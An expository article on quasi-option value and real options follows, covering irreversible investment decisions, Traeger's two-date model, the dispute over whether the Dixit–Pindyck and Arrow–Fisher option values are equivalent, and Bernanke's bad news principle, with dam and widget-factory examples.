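# Real options and quasi-option value: when to make an irreversible decision, and when to wait

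## Irreversible decisions, and why the usual cost-benefit rule can mislead

Some decisions are hard or impossible to undo, and people often have to make them before they know what the consequences are worth. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in addition to the project's expected benefits. Environmental economists call one measure of that value quasi-option value. Economists who study business investment treat the same problem under the name "real options". A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or abandon a real investment such as a factory or a mine.

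Suppose a government is considering damming a river. The dam would supply power and hold back floods, but it would also drown a valley habitat that biologists have hardly begun to study. The species there may all be common elsewhere, or one of them may matter a great deal. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) mention a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. They thought a successful hybrid might save American growers some $4 billion a year, though they call that figure highly conjectural.

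Suppose the officials weigh every outcome by its likelihood and find that the dam's benefits exceed its costs on average. This shows that, given what they know now, building the dam today is better than never building it, but not that they should build it today. The average includes the cases in which the valley turns out to be precious and the dam a mistake. By waiting for the biologists' survey, the officials could avoid those cases, though they would get the power later.

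The idea of quasi-option value grew partly out of a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. According to Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining with Environmental Risk*, cost-benefit analysis showed a positive expected net benefit for the dam, even after accounting for uncertainty. The analysis did not count the lost chance to act on later information.

### The net present value rule

The expected value of an uncertain amount is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Money received later is worth less than money received today, because money in hand can earn interest. The discount factor, β, is the value today of one unit received next period. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, β is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A payment two years away is multiplied by β².

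Net present value (NPV) is the expected benefits minus the costs of acting now instead of never, with later amounts discounted to today. Business schools usually teach the rule that a firm should invest if the present value of the expected cash flows is at least as large as the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calls this rule incorrect for irreversible investments that the investor could postpone. The rule compares investing now only with never investing, so it leaves out the option of investing later.

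Suppose, for illustration, that the dam's power and flood protection are worth $100 million after construction costs, and that the wildlife is equally likely to be worth nothing or $150 million. The expected loss of wildlife is $75 million, so building now has an NPV of $25 million and the rule favours it. Now suppose the survey will reveal the wildlife's value within a year, and the discount factor β is 0.9. If officials wait, they will build only if the wildlife proves worthless. In that case they will gain $100 million in a year's time, which is worth $90 million today. The chance of this is one half, so waiting has an expected value of $45 million, $20 million more than building now.

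### What has to be present for waiting to pay

The gain in this example depends on irreversibility, uncertainty, and information that arrives before the later choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, lists the same three conditions. The table shows the results for the dam when one of them is missing. Amounts are in millions of dollars, relative to never building.

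| Situation | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients present | 25 | 45 |
| No uncertainty: the wildlife is certainly worth 75 | 25 | 22.5 |
| No learning: the survey never reports | 25 | 22.5 |
| No irreversibility: the builder can undo everything after a year, free of charge | 47.5 | 45 |

If nothing is uncertain, delay only postpones a gain of 25. Uncertainty about the wildlife's worth doesn't justify waiting either if the officials will learn nothing new by next year, because they will then face the same odds as today.

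The last row depends on the yearly loss from the dam. If the wildlife is valuable, a permanent dam does net harm of 50, which at a β of 0.9 is equivalent to losing 5 every year forever. A builder who can recover both the valley and the money after one year loses only the first 5, so building now is worth half of 100 minus half of 5, or 47.5. The officials can learn and correct a mistake whether they build or not, so they may as well have the power in the meantime. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, make the general point that if a decision is completely and costlessly reversible, the prospect of later information need not enter the analysis.

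Delay can still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to learning. If the price of power is rising, a dam may be worth more next year than this year, even when everybody knows the price path in advance. A project that loses money in its early years may also be worth postponing, however cheap it is to undo. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues on these timing grounds that the NPV rule can fail even for reversible investments if the investor can defer them. So reversibility removes the reason for waiting in this example, but it doesn't make the NPV rule a safe guide to timing.

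For waiting to have value, it must also be possible to decide later. If the permit for the dam expires tonight, the officials cannot postpone the decision, and Pindyck agrees that the standard rule then applies. Pindyck's own examples are a mineral lease about to run out and a market that has room for only one firm and that a competitor is about to enter.

Even when all the conditions are met, waiting can be the worse choice. If the value of the power, net of construction, is 140 instead of 100, building now is worth 65 and waiting is worth 63, so the officials should build, although they may come to regret it. If it is 300, the survey is irrelevant because the dam is worth having even if the wildlife is worth 150. Costello and Kolstad say that quasi-option value is a reason to postpone a project but does not settle the decision. They surmise that for ordinary projects it matters only where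 benefits slightly outweigh expected costs. Mines, they argue, are different because the ore tends to gain value while it stays in the ground. Pindyck thinks the cost of giving up the option is often large, and that rules which omit it can be grossly wrong.

The dam example supports Pindyck on this point. Waiting is the better choice until the power is worth about 136, nearly twice the expected loss of wildlife. "Slightly" seems too narrow when the possible outcomes are this far apart and the answer is only a year away. If the outcomes were closer together, or the survey took thirty years, the example would support Costello and Kolstad instead.

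### Degrees of irreversibility

Economists call a decision irreversible if people cannot undo its consequences later, or can undo them only at a cost. The degree of irreversibility depends on how completely and how quickly people can repair the consequences, and at what cost.

Fisher and Krutilla begin with an easily corrected mistake, in which a manufacturer makes too much of a product this month. The manufacturer can store the surplus and make less next time, at negligible loss. Building too large a plant is a more lasting mistake, because the owner cannot quickly turn the plant back into money. Pindyck explains that a steel plant is useful only for making steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for it. Advertising is useful only to the firm that paid for it. Office equipment and trucks can serve almost any business, but they resell for well below their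 purchase price, even when new, because buyers suspect that the seller is getting rid of a bad one. Hiring is also partly irreversible, because training and dismissal cost money.

The most extreme cases are losses that no amount of money can repair. The geysers of Yellowstone National Park, for example, could be preserved or used for geothermal power. If a legislature protects them, it can repeal the law later. But if engineers tap the superheated water for long enough, the underground pressure falls and the eruptions stop permanently. Preservation therefore has extra value because it keeps both options open.

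Dams are less reversible than they look. Fisher and Krutilla point out that a reservoir collects sediment, and that its waterlogged banks can slide when the water level drops, as happened at the Brownlee Reservoir in Hells Canyon. Removing the dam exposes a valley with different ground, which will support different plants and animals. A felled old-growth forest may also take centuries to return, and according to Mäler and Fisher, hardy grasses may occupy the ground first and keep the original trees out.

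Often nobody knows in advance whether a change is reversible. Mäler and Fisher model this by assigning a probability to irreversibility. In their model, the best amount of development lies between the best amounts for a certainly reversible change and a certainly irreversible one, and it falls as the probability of irreversibility rises.

Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, takes a more general definition of degrees of flexibility from Jones and Ostroy, under which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, a larger set of new positions can be reached from it. An unflooded valley is more flexible than a flooded one by this definition, because a government can flood the valley for the price of a dam but cannot restore it at any price.

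### Two literatures on one problem

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity such as development reduces its net benefits in important cases, and so justifies some restriction of it. Their argument built on Kenneth Arrow's earlier work on irreversible capital investment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests, and showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The term "irreversibility effect" comes from Henry's paper and now refers to the claim that people should commit less today if they expect to learn more.

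Investment economists approached the problem through finance, by comparing an investment opportunity to a call option. A call option on a share gives its holder the right, for some period, to buy the share at a fixed price (the exercise price). Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can pay the construction cost, now or later, and receive an asset whose future value is uncertain. The firm can wait to see whether the asset's value rises before building, and if it never builds, it loses only what it spent to obtain the opportunity, for example on a patent or a plot of land. Because this limits the firm's losses, the opportunity is worth something even when building today would not be. Investing uses up the option, and Pindyck counts the value of the lost option as part of the investment's cost. A project must therefore be worth more than its construction cost, by a margin, before investing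 immediately is better than waiting.

McDonald and Siegel developed a model of this kind in 1986, for a firm choosing when to invest in a project whose value changes randomly over time. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) brought together the environmental and financial lines of work in *Investment under Uncertainty*, which reached a wide audience. According to Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, the two had developed independently until then. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that their option values were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate corrected this claim in 2005, and Traeger's paper sets out exactly how the two values are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once one has postponed the decision, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone and learn.

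### The older "option value"

Arrow and Fisher called their idea "quasi-option value" because "option value" already referred to a different idea, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 and Cicchetti and Freeman developed in 1971. The older idea concerns people who might want to visit a park one day but are not sure they will. The option price is the most such a person would pay today to keep the park available, whether or not they later visit. Option value in this older sense is the option price minus the person's expected benefit from the park.

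Risk aversion causes the difference, which can be positive or negative. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that if a visitor's future wish to see Yellowstone is unrelated to future income, risk aversion makes the option value positive. But a risk-averse person might value the park at $20 in a prosperous year and at nothing in a lean one, with each equally likely. The expected benefit is $10. A fixed charge of $10 would also be due in lean years, when money is scarce and the park is no use to them, so they will agree to pay only less than $10, which makes the option value negative.

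Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, and it cannot be negative, because a decision maker who receives information can ignore it. Unlike the older option value, which corrects the amount a person would pay for the park, quasi-option value is the gain from making decisions in a better order. The OECD chapter warns analysts against adding it to a list of a forest's values.

### Posing the problem for a machine

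Three terms describe the same problem for any agent, whether a government or a computer program. A state is the situation the agent is in. For the dam, it includes whether the valley is dry or under water and what the officials currently believe about the wildlife. Graham-Tomasi makes beliefs part of the state, so a survey result changes the state just as pouring concrete does. A policy (Graham-Tomasi's word is "plan") is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Build today" is one policy, and "wait for the survey, then build if the species are common" is another. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent, and in fuller models the number also depends on the action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards, each discounted by β for every period before it arrives. In these terms, flooding the valley is irreversible because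 no policy leads from the resulting states back to a dry valley with its wildlife intact.

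## Calculating the value of waiting when there are two dates

In the dam example, the $45 million value of waiting combines two gains. Officials who wait can still build later, and they learn what the wildlife is worth before they decide. Traeger separates these gains in a model with two dates. Confusing them has caused much of the disagreement over option value.

### Three values for holding back

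At date 1 the decision maker either carries out a project (x₁ = 1) or waits (x₁ = 0). The choice at date 2 is x₂, again 1 or 0. The project is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Whatever is uncertain at date 1, such as the worth of a habitat or the demand for a product, is denoted θ. In this model, the decision maker learns θ between the two dates whether or not the project has gone ahead. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where u₂ is welfare from date 2 onwards, discounted to date 1.

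In Traeger's main example, the project costs 1 and pays either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The payoff is the value, when the investment is made, of all the benefits that follow. Starting one period later therefore multiplies both the cost and the payoff by β, and never starting is worth 0.

```
Date 1                  News       Date 2                  Value at date 1

Act (x₁ = 1) ────────┬─ good ───── no choice left          −1 + 4 = 3
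                     └─ bad ────── no choice left          −1 + 0 = −1

Hold back (x₁ = 0) ──┬─ good ──┬── act (x₂ = 1)            β(−1 + 4) = 3β
                     │         └── never act (x₂ = 0)      0
                     └─ bad ───┬── act (x₂ = 1)            β(−1 + 0) = −β
                               └── never act (x₂ = 0)      0
```

The value of acting now, V(1), is the average of 3 and −1, which is 1. It doesn't depend on how much the decision maker will learn, because they have no choice left to make at date 2. The value of holding back depends on what the decision maker can do at date 2, and Traeger calculates it under three assumptions. In the table, E means "the expected value of", and the superscripts stand for never, postponement and learning.

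| At date 2 the decision maker can | Value of holding back at date 1 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing (the choice is now or never) | Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E u₂(0, 0, θ) | 0 |
| decide again, but without news | Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E u₂(0, 0, θ), E u₂(0, 1, θ)} | β |
| decide again, knowing θ | Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)} | 3β/2 |

Without news, the decision maker at date 2 faces the same average gain of 1 as before, one period late, so waiting is worth β. With news, the decision maker acts only if the payoff is 4, which gives 3β half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3β/2 on average. The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Someone without news averages over θ before picking the better choice, while someone with news picks the better choice for each θ, and the formula then averages the results.

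### QOV, SOV and the rule for acting now

The quantities in the decision rule are differences between these values:

- NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from acting now instead of never.
- Simple option value, SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from being able to act later instead of never, when nothing new is learned.
- Quasi-option value, QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from being able to use the news, given that one has held back.

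Acting now is better than waiting if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides. The left side becomes NPV and the right side becomes QOV + SOV, so the decision maker should act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

In the example, NPV is 1, SOV is β and QOV is β/2. Waiting is better than acting now if SOV + QOV, or 3β/2, is greater than 1, so β must be greater than 2/3. This corresponds to an interest rate below 50 per cent per period. At β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and acting now is worth 1.

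The rule is simpler when delay changes only the date of the project, as it does here. If NPV is positive, SOV equals β × NPV. Waiting therefore gives up one period's interest on the gain, (1 − β) × NPV, and is worthwhile if QOV is larger than that. At β = 0.9, the interest given up is 0.1 and QOV is 0.45. The good payoff would have to rise from 4 to 11 before acting at once became as good as waiting, and the NPV would then be 4.5 times the project's cost. An NPV well above zero is therefore weak evidence for acting now, at least when information that resolves all the uncertainty will arrive within one period.

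### Why QOV cannot be negative

Take any two uncertain amounts, a and b. Whatever happens, the larger of them is at least as large as a, so the expected value of the larger is at least E a. By the same reasoning it is at least E b. It follows that

E max{a, b} ≥ max{E a, E b}.

Let a be u₂(0, 0, θ), the welfare from never acting, and let b be u₂(0, 1, θ), the welfare from acting at date 2. Since max(a, b) is never less than a or b, E[max(a, b)] ≥ max(E[a], E[b]). Adding u₁(0) to both sides gives Vˡ(0) ≥ Vᵖ(0), so QOV is at least zero. Fisher gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, which states that the expected value of a convex function is at least the function of the expected value. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, and the maximum is a convex function.

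The two sides are equal when one choice is at least as good as the other for every possible θ. News then cannot improve the decision, however uncertain the payoffs are. If the project paid 2 or 4 instead of 0 or 4, it would be worth doing in either case and QOV would be zero. The proof also assumes that the news is free. If the news comes from a paid survey, the survey is worth commissioning only if QOV is at least its price.

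SOV cannot be negative either, since a person who may act later can always decline to.

QOV depends on the mistakes that the news prevents. If the best plan without news is to go ahead at date 2, the news helps only by revealing a loss in time to avoid it, so QOV is the expected loss avoided. If the best plan without news is to drop the project, the news helps only by revealing a profit, so QOV is the expected profit gained. The plan that is better on average also has the smaller expected loss from mistakes, so QOV is always the smaller of these two amounts. In the example, the expected loss avoided is β/2 and the expected profit gained is 3β/2, so QOV is β/2. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a conference paper, derives this result in the language of finance, where the expected profit is the value of a call option and the avoided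 loss is the value of a put, the right to sell at a fixed price.

In Traeger's second example, the project still costs 1 but pays 0 or 2. Its NPV is zero, yet its QOV is also β/2. Doubling the good payoff makes the project far more attractive but doesn't change QOV, because the worst mistake is still to spend 1 and get nothing back. If the good payoff falls to 1.5, the NPV is −1/4, the best plan without news is to drop the project, and QOV falls to β/4.

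### A conditional value of information

Decision theorists already had a measure of what news is worth. They compare how well a person does with the news and without it, and let the person make the best choice at date 1 in each case. In the notation used here, this value of information is

max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that QOV is distinct from the value of information. QOV is a conditional value of information, measuring what the news is worth to someone who has held back at date 1, whether or not holding back was wise. In the example, at β = 0.9, waiting gains 1.35 with the news and 0.9 without it, so QOV is 0.45. But a person who expected no news would have acted at once and gained 1, so the value of information is only 0.35.

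Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, compare QOV with the value of information in each possible case. If holding back is best with or without the prospect of news, the two are equal. If acting at once is best either way, the value of information is zero because nobody would use the news, but QOV can still be positive. At β = 0.5, for instance, Traeger's project should go ahead immediately, and its QOV is 0.25. In the remaining case, just described, the prospect of news changes the best choice from acting to holding back, and QOV is again larger. The prospect of news cannot change the best choice from holding back to acting, because it adds value only to holding back. QOV is therefore never below the value of information. Hanemann warns that some of these conclusions need modifying when the decision maker can develop any fraction of an area instead of all or nothing.

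Fisher and Hanemann suggest that an analyst could measure QOV by asking planners what they would pay for information about a site's future benefits, assuming they do not develop it now. This assumption matters because development is irreversible, so the information is useful only to a planner who has waited. Fisher and Hanemann admit that the question is complicated and suited to a sophisticated official, not a member of the public.

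### The Dixit–Pindyck value

Dixit and Pindyck measure the whole advantage of having more time. They take the best that the decision maker can do when allowed to act now or later, with learning, and subtract the best that is possible when the choice is now or never:

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

In the 0-or-4 example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is max{1, 3β/2} − 1. At β = 0.9 it is 0.35, while QOV is 0.45. It is zero if β is below 2/3, because the decision maker would act now even if allowed to wait. In the 0-or-2 example, acting now and never acting are both worth 0, so the Dixit–Pindyck value comes entirely from learning and equals QOV, at β/2.

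If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, the ordinary NPV rule applies, and the decision-maker should act if NPV is positive and drop the project if NPV is negative. A value of zero can therefore mean either that the project is worth doing now rather than later or that it is not worth doing at any date.

The table gives the results at β = 0.9. Its last row changes Traeger's example so that the project costs 3 if started today and 1 if started next period, perhaps because machinery is scarce today.

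| Project | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 0 or 1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Costs 1, pays 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Costs 1, pays 0 or 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Costs 3 today or 1 next period, pays 0 or 4 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

Waiting is best in every row, but the Dixit–Pindyck value equals QOV in two rows, is smaller in one and is much larger in another.

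### The dispute over equivalence

Fisher claimed in 1997 that the two option values are equivalent, and a journal published the claim in 2000. If the claim were true, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on investment, including those on pricing financial options. Fisher described this "license" as perhaps the more important benefit of the exercise.

The proof starts from the Dixit–Pindyck formula and rewrites both of its maxima in the terms of the environmental model. The maximum with learning is correctly given as max{V(1), Vˡ(0)}. But for the now-or-never benchmark, Fisher writes max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)} where Dixit and Pindyck have max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}. Fisher argues that wild land yields benefits even if nobody develops it, and that deciding against development today leaves it possible tomorrow. Neither point justifies the change, because Vⁿ(0) already includes the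 benefits of wild land and a now-or-never benchmark has to exclude the possibility of developing tomorrow.

Fisher then subtracts one maximum from the other, treats the remaining terms as identical, and is left with Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), which is QOV. This step assumes that waiting is worth more than acting now in both maxima. In the 0-or-4 example at β = 0.9, that is true only with learning. Acting now is worth 1, while waiting is worth 1.35 with learning and 0.9 without it. Even with Fisher's benchmark, the correct difference is therefore 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, but the proof gives 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45.

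The project with the falling cost isolates the problem with the benchmark. For this project, waiting does have the higher value in both of Fisher's maxima (1.35 against −1, and 0.9 against −1), so the subtraction is sound and gives 0.45. But the Dixit–Pindyck value is 1.35. The difference of 0.9 is the SOV, the gain from starting when machinery is cheaper, which does not depend on news.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in Fisher's proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the sum of QOV and a "pure postponement value". In Traeger's notation the pure postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1), or SOV − NPV, the gain or loss from acting later instead of now when nobody learns anything. It can be negative, so it is not an option value. In the 0-or-4 example it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and adding it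 to the QOV of 0.45 gives the correct Dixit–Pindyck value of 0.35. The sum holds when waiting is best with learning and acting is best in the now-or-never comparison.

In the discussion paper *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) partly defended Fisher against an earlier version of this critique. They thought that Fisher might have tacitly assumed that the decision maker holds back at date 1 with or without learning. Under that assumption, and with Vᵖ(0) as the benchmark, the subtraction is correct. In their view, Mensink and Requate had overlooked this case, and Fisher had overlooked the case in which acting now is best without learning. However, this defence depends on a benchmark that Dixit and Pindyck did not use. It also leaves out the projects for which an option value matters most, those that the ordinary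 NPV rule would approve today.

According to *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that the values are equal only in special cases. The wording of Fisher's own work also changed. The 1997 paper stated that postponing a decision would gain nothing if the decision maker did not learn by waiting. In a later chapter, Mäler and Fisher still call the two ideas sides of the same coin, but they concede in a parenthesis that the option to postpone can be valuable without new information, depending on how the problem is formulated.

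Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the relation that covers every case:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋.

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and [x]₋ means x if x is negative and zero otherwise. QOV + SOV is the full gain from waiting rather than giving up the project for good. The formula subtracts the NPV if it is positive, because the decision maker could have gained that much by acting at once. The last term is nonzero only when acting now is better than waiting. It then raises the total from a negative number to zero, since nobody has to use an option. With β = 0.6, for instance, QOV + SOV − NPV in the 0-or-4 example is 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, so the last term adds 0.1 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero.

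When delay changes only the date and waiting is best, the Dixit–Pindyck value equals the QOV if the project's NPV is zero or negative. In the same case, if the NPV is positive, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the QOV minus the interest lost by waiting, (1 − β) × NPV.

The finance paper also argues that Hanemann made an error, because QOV can be smaller than the value of information. This argument depends on equating the value of information with the Dixit–Pindyck value. The two are equal when delay changes only the date, but they differ for the project with the falling cost. Its Dixit–Pindyck value is 1.35, while its value of information, as Fisher and Hanemann define it, is 0.45, equal to QOV. Hanemann's bound, that QOV is never smaller than the value of information, therefore still holds.

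### Errors in using the numbers

A common mistake is to compare NPV with QOV alone. For the dam, NPV is $25 million and QOV is $22.5 million, which seems to favor building now. But SOV is also $22.5 million, because the officials could still build next year even if they learned nothing new. Waiting is therefore worth $45 million, the sum of SOV and QOV, and building now loses $20 million compared with waiting.

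*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* reworks a well-known example from Dixit and Pindyck in which the same thing happens. A widget factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period for ever. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next period the price will be either 100 or 300 permanently, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, investing now has an NPV of 600. A firm that waits will invest only if the price rises, and that plan is worth 773 today. QOV is 227, which is less than the NPV of investing now, but SOV adds 545, so waiting is better. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600, or 173.

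The mistake has a respectable source, since some presentations compare QOV alone with the benefits of development in the current period only. Fisher and Hanemann's own example is the wild relative of corn from Mexico. They assume a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat yields any benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, and QOV is $0.328 billion. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that developers should leave the habitat alone unless the current-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

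That conclusion is right for their model, in which land is equally productive in the second period whether it is developed then or in the first. The difference in expected future benefits, $2.348 billion, is therefore part of both NPV and SOV and cancels out. If development yielded $0.2 billion more than preservation in the current period, NPV would be $2.548 billion and QOV + SOV would be $2.676 billion, so the habitat should be preserved. An analyst who compared the ordinary NPV with only the $0.328 billion QOV would clear the habitat.

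Adding QOV to a Dixit–Pindyck value is also a mistake, because it counts the gain from learning twice. For the dam, the sum would be a meaningless 42.5. An analyst also should not require NPV to exceed the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is 20 for the dam. NPV has already been subtracted from that value, so a positive value is enough to justify waiting. The two concepts have been confused in journals too. *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"* objects that Coggins and Ramezani (1998) treated quasi-option value as identical to the Dixit–Pindyck value.

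Opinions differ on which value analysts should report. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* sees little practical use for QOV. If the factory's current earnings rise by 10, there is more reason to invest sooner, and the Dixit–Pindyck value falls by 10, but QOV does not change. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value guides the decision more directly, but prefers QOV and SOV together for showing what the trade-off consists of. Comparing V(1) with Vˡ(0) is enough if officials only need to decide whether to invest now. QOV is the useful figure once they have put a project on hold and want to know how much a study would be worth.

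A QOV that is tiny compared with a site's total value can still reverse a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a 1996 study by Albers, Fisher and Hanemann of Khao Yai National Park in central Thailand and some adjoining forest. The study divided the land into four plots and planned their use over three 12-year periods. Each plot could stay preserved, be used for small-scale farming and more intensive extraction, or be irreversibly converted to permanent agriculture and eucalyptus plantations. The future benefits of preservation were uncertain, and would be high if the forest kept a viable population of Asian elephants and low if tourism declined.

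Albers and colleagues calculated the best plan twice, once using only expected values and once assuming that managers would learn the current benefits at the start of each period. The plans were the same for three of the four plots. For the fourth, the best use was development under expected values but preservation with learning, a difference of half the local parkland. The option value was only 1.6 per cent of the total value of the land, but it changed the decision because it only had to exceed the difference in value between the two best uses of that plot.

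## Calculating when to invest when the project's value keeps changing

In the two-date model, all the news arrived between the first date and the second. A firm considering a new factory can seldom count on that, because prices will keep changing in later years. It needs to know how valuable the project must become before investing is better than waiting longer. Pindyck works toward the answer from a case with only one piece of news.

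This example uses the widget factory from the previous section at half the size. The factory costs $800, and a widget now sells for $100. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is again 10 per cent, and the firm discounts at that rate because its shareholders can diversify the risk away.

Building now has an NPV of 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price is then 150 gives a 50% chance of an 850 profit, which is worth about 386 today. The difference, about 86, is the Dixit–Pindyck value.

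With these prices, waiting is better as long as the factory costs more than 642. At a cost of 800, the firm should build at once only if the chance of a price rise exceeds 88 per cent. Selling widgets in advance on a futures market would remove the fluctuations in the firm's income but leave the NPV of building now at 300.

### The bad news principle

Comparing the two plans outcome by outcome shows where the 86 comes from.

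| Next year's price | Build now | Wait, and build only at 150 | Advantage of building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 + 1,500 − 800 = 800 | 1,500 − 727 = 773 | 27 |
| 50 | 100 + 500 − 800 = −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Average | 300 | 386 | −86 |

If the price rises, the firm ends up with the same factory under either plan, and the 1,500 from later sales cancels. By building early it gains one year's revenue of 100 and loses 73, the saving from paying the construction cost a year later. If the price falls, the early builder is stuck with a loss of 200. With β = 1/1.1, the firm should build now only if

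100 − (1 − β) × 800 > ½ × (β × 800 − 500).

The left side, 27, is the cost of a year's delay. The right side, 114, is the quasi-option value, which is the chance of bad news times the loss that waiting would avoid. Neither side depends on the good price. If it were 1,500 instead of 150, waiting would still be better by the same 86, even though the NPV of building now would be 7,050, almost nine times the cost of the factory.

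Economists call this the bad news principle, after Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). Bernanke had already stated the rule in a 1980 working paper with the same title. A firm should invest if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The size of the possible good news doesn't affect the decision, though its probability does, as long as the good price is high enough to justify building, which in this example means above about 73.

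*Long-term Commitments, Dynamic Optimization, and the Business Cycle* (Bernanke, 1979) attributes the asymmetry to how much of a mistake the firm can undo. A firm that wrongly waits can invest next period and recover most of the loss, while a firm that wrongly invests bears the loss for the life of the investment. A project can therefore become more valuable on average but less worth starting today. Suppose the good widget price rises from 150 to 200 and the bad one falls from 50 to 45. NPV rises from 300 to 525, but the advantage of waiting also grows, from 86 to 111.

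Bernanke wanted to explain why investment collapses in some years and booms in others. One of his examples is an economy that imports energy and suddenly faces a cartel of exporters. Nobody knows how long the cartel will last, so firms can't tell whether to buy machines that save energy or machines that use it freely. They may buy neither until they find out, even if both kinds of machine have higher expected returns than idle money.

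Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, shows that the principle still holds when news keeps arriving. In this model, profit moves up or down one step each period, and a firm considers waiting to enter until profit reaches the next step up. Let E be the present value of the profits it would miss in the meantime, B the average discount factor until that moment, and I the cost of entry. Profits after that moment are the same either way, so they cancel out of the comparison. Entering now is better if the missed profits exceed the saving from paying the entry cost later, which means E > (1 − B) × I.

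A price ceiling or a top tax bracket that reduces only profits above the entry level therefore lowers the project's value without changing when the firm should enter. In the widget example, a price cap of 110 would cut the NPV of building now by 200, from 300 to 100, and the value of waiting by the same amount.

### Geometric Brownian motion

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal's benefits, V, change from year to year. Its cost, I, includes the lost recreation as well as the construction. The government can build whenever it likes, but it cannot restore the park afterwards. McDonald and Siegel (1986) published the model in a journal. It became the standard starting point, and Dixit and Pindyck's book builds on it.

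The model assumes that V follows a geometric Brownian motion. In each short interval, V changes by a steady percentage, the drift, plus a random percentage that does not depend on what happened before. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the random part over a year. If σ is 20 per cent and there is no drift, a project worth 100 today has roughly a two-in-three chance of being worth between about 82 and 122 in a year. Uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so the range in percentage terms is about twice as wide after four years. V can fall very low but never below zero.

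The firm always knows the project's current value, V, but the future value stays uncertain, so waiting never settles the question as it did in the widget example. Instead, the firm waits until V reaches the investment threshold, V*, the level at which it is better off starting the project than keeping the right to start it later.

A firm would never invest if waiting cost it nothing. An investor who owns an apartment building collects rent, while one who holds only the right to buy it does not. The payout rate, δ, is this lost income as a share of the project's value, V. The owner's total return is the payout rate plus the drift.

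### Deriving the threshold

F(V) is the value of the opportunity to invest. We assume for now that the firm is indifferent to risk, so it requires an average return equal to the interest rate r on everything it owns. The project pays out at rate δ, so its value must grow at r − δ on average. The opportunity pays nothing until the firm invests, so its whole return must come from growth in F.

To find that growth, consider a small change in V, written ΔV. It changes F by approximately

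F′(V) × ΔV + ½F″(V) × (ΔV)²,

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Over a short time Δt, the average of ΔV is (r − δ)VΔt and the average of (ΔV)² is σ²V²Δt. The second term matters because F curves upward: a rise in V adds more to F than an equal fall takes away. Setting the expected growth equal to the required return gives

½σ²V²F″(V) + (r − δ)VF′(V) − rF(V) = 0.

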